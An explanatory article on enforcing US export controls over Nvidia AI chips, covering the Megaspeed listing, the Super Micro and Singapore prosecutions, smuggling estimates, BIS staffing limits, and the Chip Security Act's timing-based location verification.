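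Chris McGuire, the former US official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips because BIS had left out the "Footnote 4" designation. That designation brings more foreign-made goods under the EAR when a listed company is involved, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, the advanced computing rule already covers such chips worldwide.

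Tom's Hardware is right about the H200, which is subject to the EAR wherever TSMC makes it. The listing also matters in practice because Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial, while other companies in Singapore get case-by-case review. McGuire's point holds for weaker chips. A Taiwanese-made H20 is below the thresholds in 3A090, so the advanced computing rule doesn't cover it, and the listing may not cover it either unless the chip contains enough US content.

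### Why the listing took so long

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List, as BIS explained in the Federal Register in September 2025. Commerce chairs the committee, which needs only a majority to add a company. It is therefore unclear why Megaspeed stayed off the list if, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, several departments had wanted it there for months.

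The delay affected other companies too. Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the US government was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with China. Megaspeed's listing followed two weeks of publicity about Nvidia's chief executive and criticism from both parties in Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter on 15 November that his department had delayed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said after the listing that the department still had to explain why it took so long.

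An Entity List designation is probably the strongest measure BIS can take against a company abroad, so a year without using it weakened the controls, whatever the regulations required. Listing a company warns it that investigators are watching, which can be a good reason to wait. But Megaspeed had known of BIS's interest since the June 2025 visit, so that reason doesn't explain much here.

### Super Micro: a criminal case in an American court

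In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia B200, H100 and H200 chips to China without licences. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor.

Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of all the purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted goods. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports the narrower allegation that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

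Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and obstruction of justice. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two, Liaw and Chang, who are presumed innocent. US authorities arrested Liaw in March. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he denies the charges. Chang remains a fugitive.

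Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company has cut ties with all three men, and it said in August 2026 that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme.

The case was easier to bring than one against Megaspeed would be. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, so sending them abroad was plainly an export, and prosecutors did not need to argue that US jurisdiction follows chips overseas. Two of the three accused were also within reach of American courts.

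It also shows how little an inspection can prove. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers in December 2025. The servers were supposed to be in storage, but prosecutors say they had already gone to China. BIS officers can count machines and read labels, but the company being inspected chooses what they see.

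The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also claims an "eighteen-fold increase" in export penalties over the Biden administration, but doesn't give the amounts. Under Biden, BIS fined Seagate alone $300 million, so an eighteen-fold increase in total penalties would mean at least $5.4 billion. The department may instead be comparing averages or a narrower set of cases.

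### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police can't charge a company merely for sending a server containing an H200 to China without a BIS licence. But if the company lied to obtain the server, it may have committed fraud under Singapore law.

American rules still matter indirectly. Dell and Super Micro ask buyers to identify the end users of their servers, largely because the EAR make it risky not to. A buyer who answers falsely deceives the supplier, and Singapore can prosecute that deception without taking a position on the American rule.

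Singapore charged three men on this basis in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). In July it brought further charges against them and charged companies for the first time. Police say three of the accused, who ran a group of businesses called Aperia, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore police block disposal of S$55M Good Class Bungalow* reports that the fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. The courts have not ruled on any of the charges.

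On 13 November 2026, Singapore prosecutors charged a fifth person with 41 offences for allegedly consenting to money laundering by two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the total was close to $100 million, each server cost about $109,000 on average, far less than a machine with eight H200s. Singapore says only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and the average price supports that caution.

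Prosecuting these cases as fraud has the advantage that almost every country has a law against it. A Singaporean court doesn't have to decide whether Washington may regulate a Taiwanese server, the kind of US claim that European governments resisted in 1982. But the charge only works if someone was deceived. If a dealer told a supplier that the servers were going to Shenzhen and the supplier sold them anyway, the dealer would not have deceived the supplier. A data centre that openly rented chips to a Chinese company would not commit fraud either, even if it needed a BIS licence to do so.

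Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November 2026 that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there, and that his government knew exactly how data centres in the country were using advanced chips. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, agreed the same day to work on practical arrangements for keeping Singapore's users supplied. Singapore is therefore offering access and information, which BIS can consider when it reviews licence applications, but neither offer commits Singapore to enforcing section 744.24.

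### Malaysia and Thailand

Malaysia likewise says that it recognises United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries. Its July 2025 permit rule is based on its own Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The rule requires anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. It relies on the act's catch-all section, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list but may be misused.

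The Malaysian trade ministry described the chips its rule covers as "of US origin". Under the EAR's use of the term, this would exclude most of Nvidia's production, because BIS treats a chip made in Taiwan as foreign-produced. The ministry presumably meant American-designed chips, since the rule would otherwise have little purpose.

The permit gives Malaysian customs officers grounds under local law to stop a shipment, which they lacked when only American law applied. But it covers only goods that leave or pass through Malaysia, so the government can't use it to learn who uses a server that stays in Johor. After The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers were training models on rented servers in Malaysia, the ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken local law. To learn of such cases routinely, the ministry would have needed a rule requiring data centres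 to disclose their customers or their chips.

Thai officials have less legal authority to act. The country's main law on dual-use goods, passed in 2019, aims to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Officials might use it to stop a shipment to a missile laboratory, but it doesn't clearly cover an H200 meant for a Chinese video app. BIS's listing of Megaspeed's Thai company takes effect regardless, because it binds the suppliers and doesn't require the Thai government to do anything.

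### How many chips reach China this way

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so every estimate extrapolates from the deals that someone discovered:

| Source | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000 | Press reports, with assumptions about undetected deals |
| The Financial Times, July 2025 | Three months from April 2025 | At least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips | Sales contracts, company filings and people involved |
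| Super Micro indictment, March 2026 | Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers | Prosecutors' allegations about one scheme |

At $50,000 per chip, the newspaper's figure comes to at least 20,000 chips in a quarter, and the indictment's to about 10,000 in roughly three weeks. The periods overlap, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

If the prosecutors are right, a single scheme moved about as many chips in those weeks as the low end of the think tank's estimate for all of 2024. The low end is therefore hard to believe, even allowing for growth between the two years. The case is much weaker evidence about the high end. The median of 140,000 is still a reasonable figure to use for 2024, as long as it is treated as an estimate.

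### A dozen officers

In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 employees to work on controls covering goods from machine tools to disk drives. About a dozen were export control officers stationed abroad. The Center for a New American Security found that a single officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress raised BIS's budget from about $191 million to $235 million for 2026, less than the $303 million the administration had requested.

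The data centre that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia would have about 36,000 chips, or 4,500 servers at eight chips each. An officer who checked one server's serial number a minute would need 75 hours to check them all. In practice officers check a sample, and their results cover only what was there during the visit. The November 2026 rule adds licence applications for five more countries and an unknown number of data centres whose customers can change quickly.

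BIS has tried to make up for this by relying on suppliers and other kinds of surveillance. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they considered likely to go to China. Trackers can help with shipments officials already suspect, but not with thousands of ordinary ones.

### Chips that report their own location

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to build some of the checking into the chips. His version would give the Commerce Department six months to require that covered chips be equipped with location verification before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill also calls for a study of further security features.

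The usual proposal doesn't rely on satellite positioning, which works badly inside a data centre and is easy to fake. It uses the time a message takes to travel:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The chip's greatest possible distance from the server is therefore:

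distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because signals can't travel faster than light. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer in practice because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum.

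A slow or missing reply doesn't prove that a chip is in the wrong place. Congestion can delay a reply even from a nearby chip, and a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection. The method is therefore good at confirming that chips are where they should be, but poor at finding those that aren't. It would still help an agency with one officer for the region, who could visit the data centres whose chips had stopped replying. The check also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, so it depends on the hardware that protects the key.

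Nvidia objects that building controls into chips creates weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Its security chief, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" and should not have them. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but a weaker one against a signed reply to a timing message, which gives the sender no power over the chip. Still, the bill's study of further features gives Nvidia reason to worry about what might come next. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that can verify a chip's location by much the same method. Installation is optional, so the customers BIS most wants to find probably won't use it.

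Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil could have the same worry, and Huawei would have reason to encourage it. Lawful operators could benefit, since BIS might grant licences faster if it could confirm from Washington that earlier deliveries had not been moved, but the bill as introduced doesn't guarantee faster licensing.

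The larger limitation is that a chip's location is relevant only to the destination test. If a Malaysian company rents 10,000 H200s to a developer in Shenzhen, location verification will correctly show that every chip is in Malaysia. Verification would have been useful against the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, but it would give BIS no information about the rentals that section 744.24 restricts.

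The case for requiring location checks is therefore good but narrow. A timing check is cheap compared with sending officers abroad, and it would have shown within days that a warehouse full of servers was not responding. Congress would do better to limit the requirement to location, which would address much of Nvidia's objection, and to let the industry choose the method.

In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, which still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature. Under the act as introduced in 2025, an H200 already running in Johor would need the security feature it requires only if the chip's owner sold it or moved it abroad.
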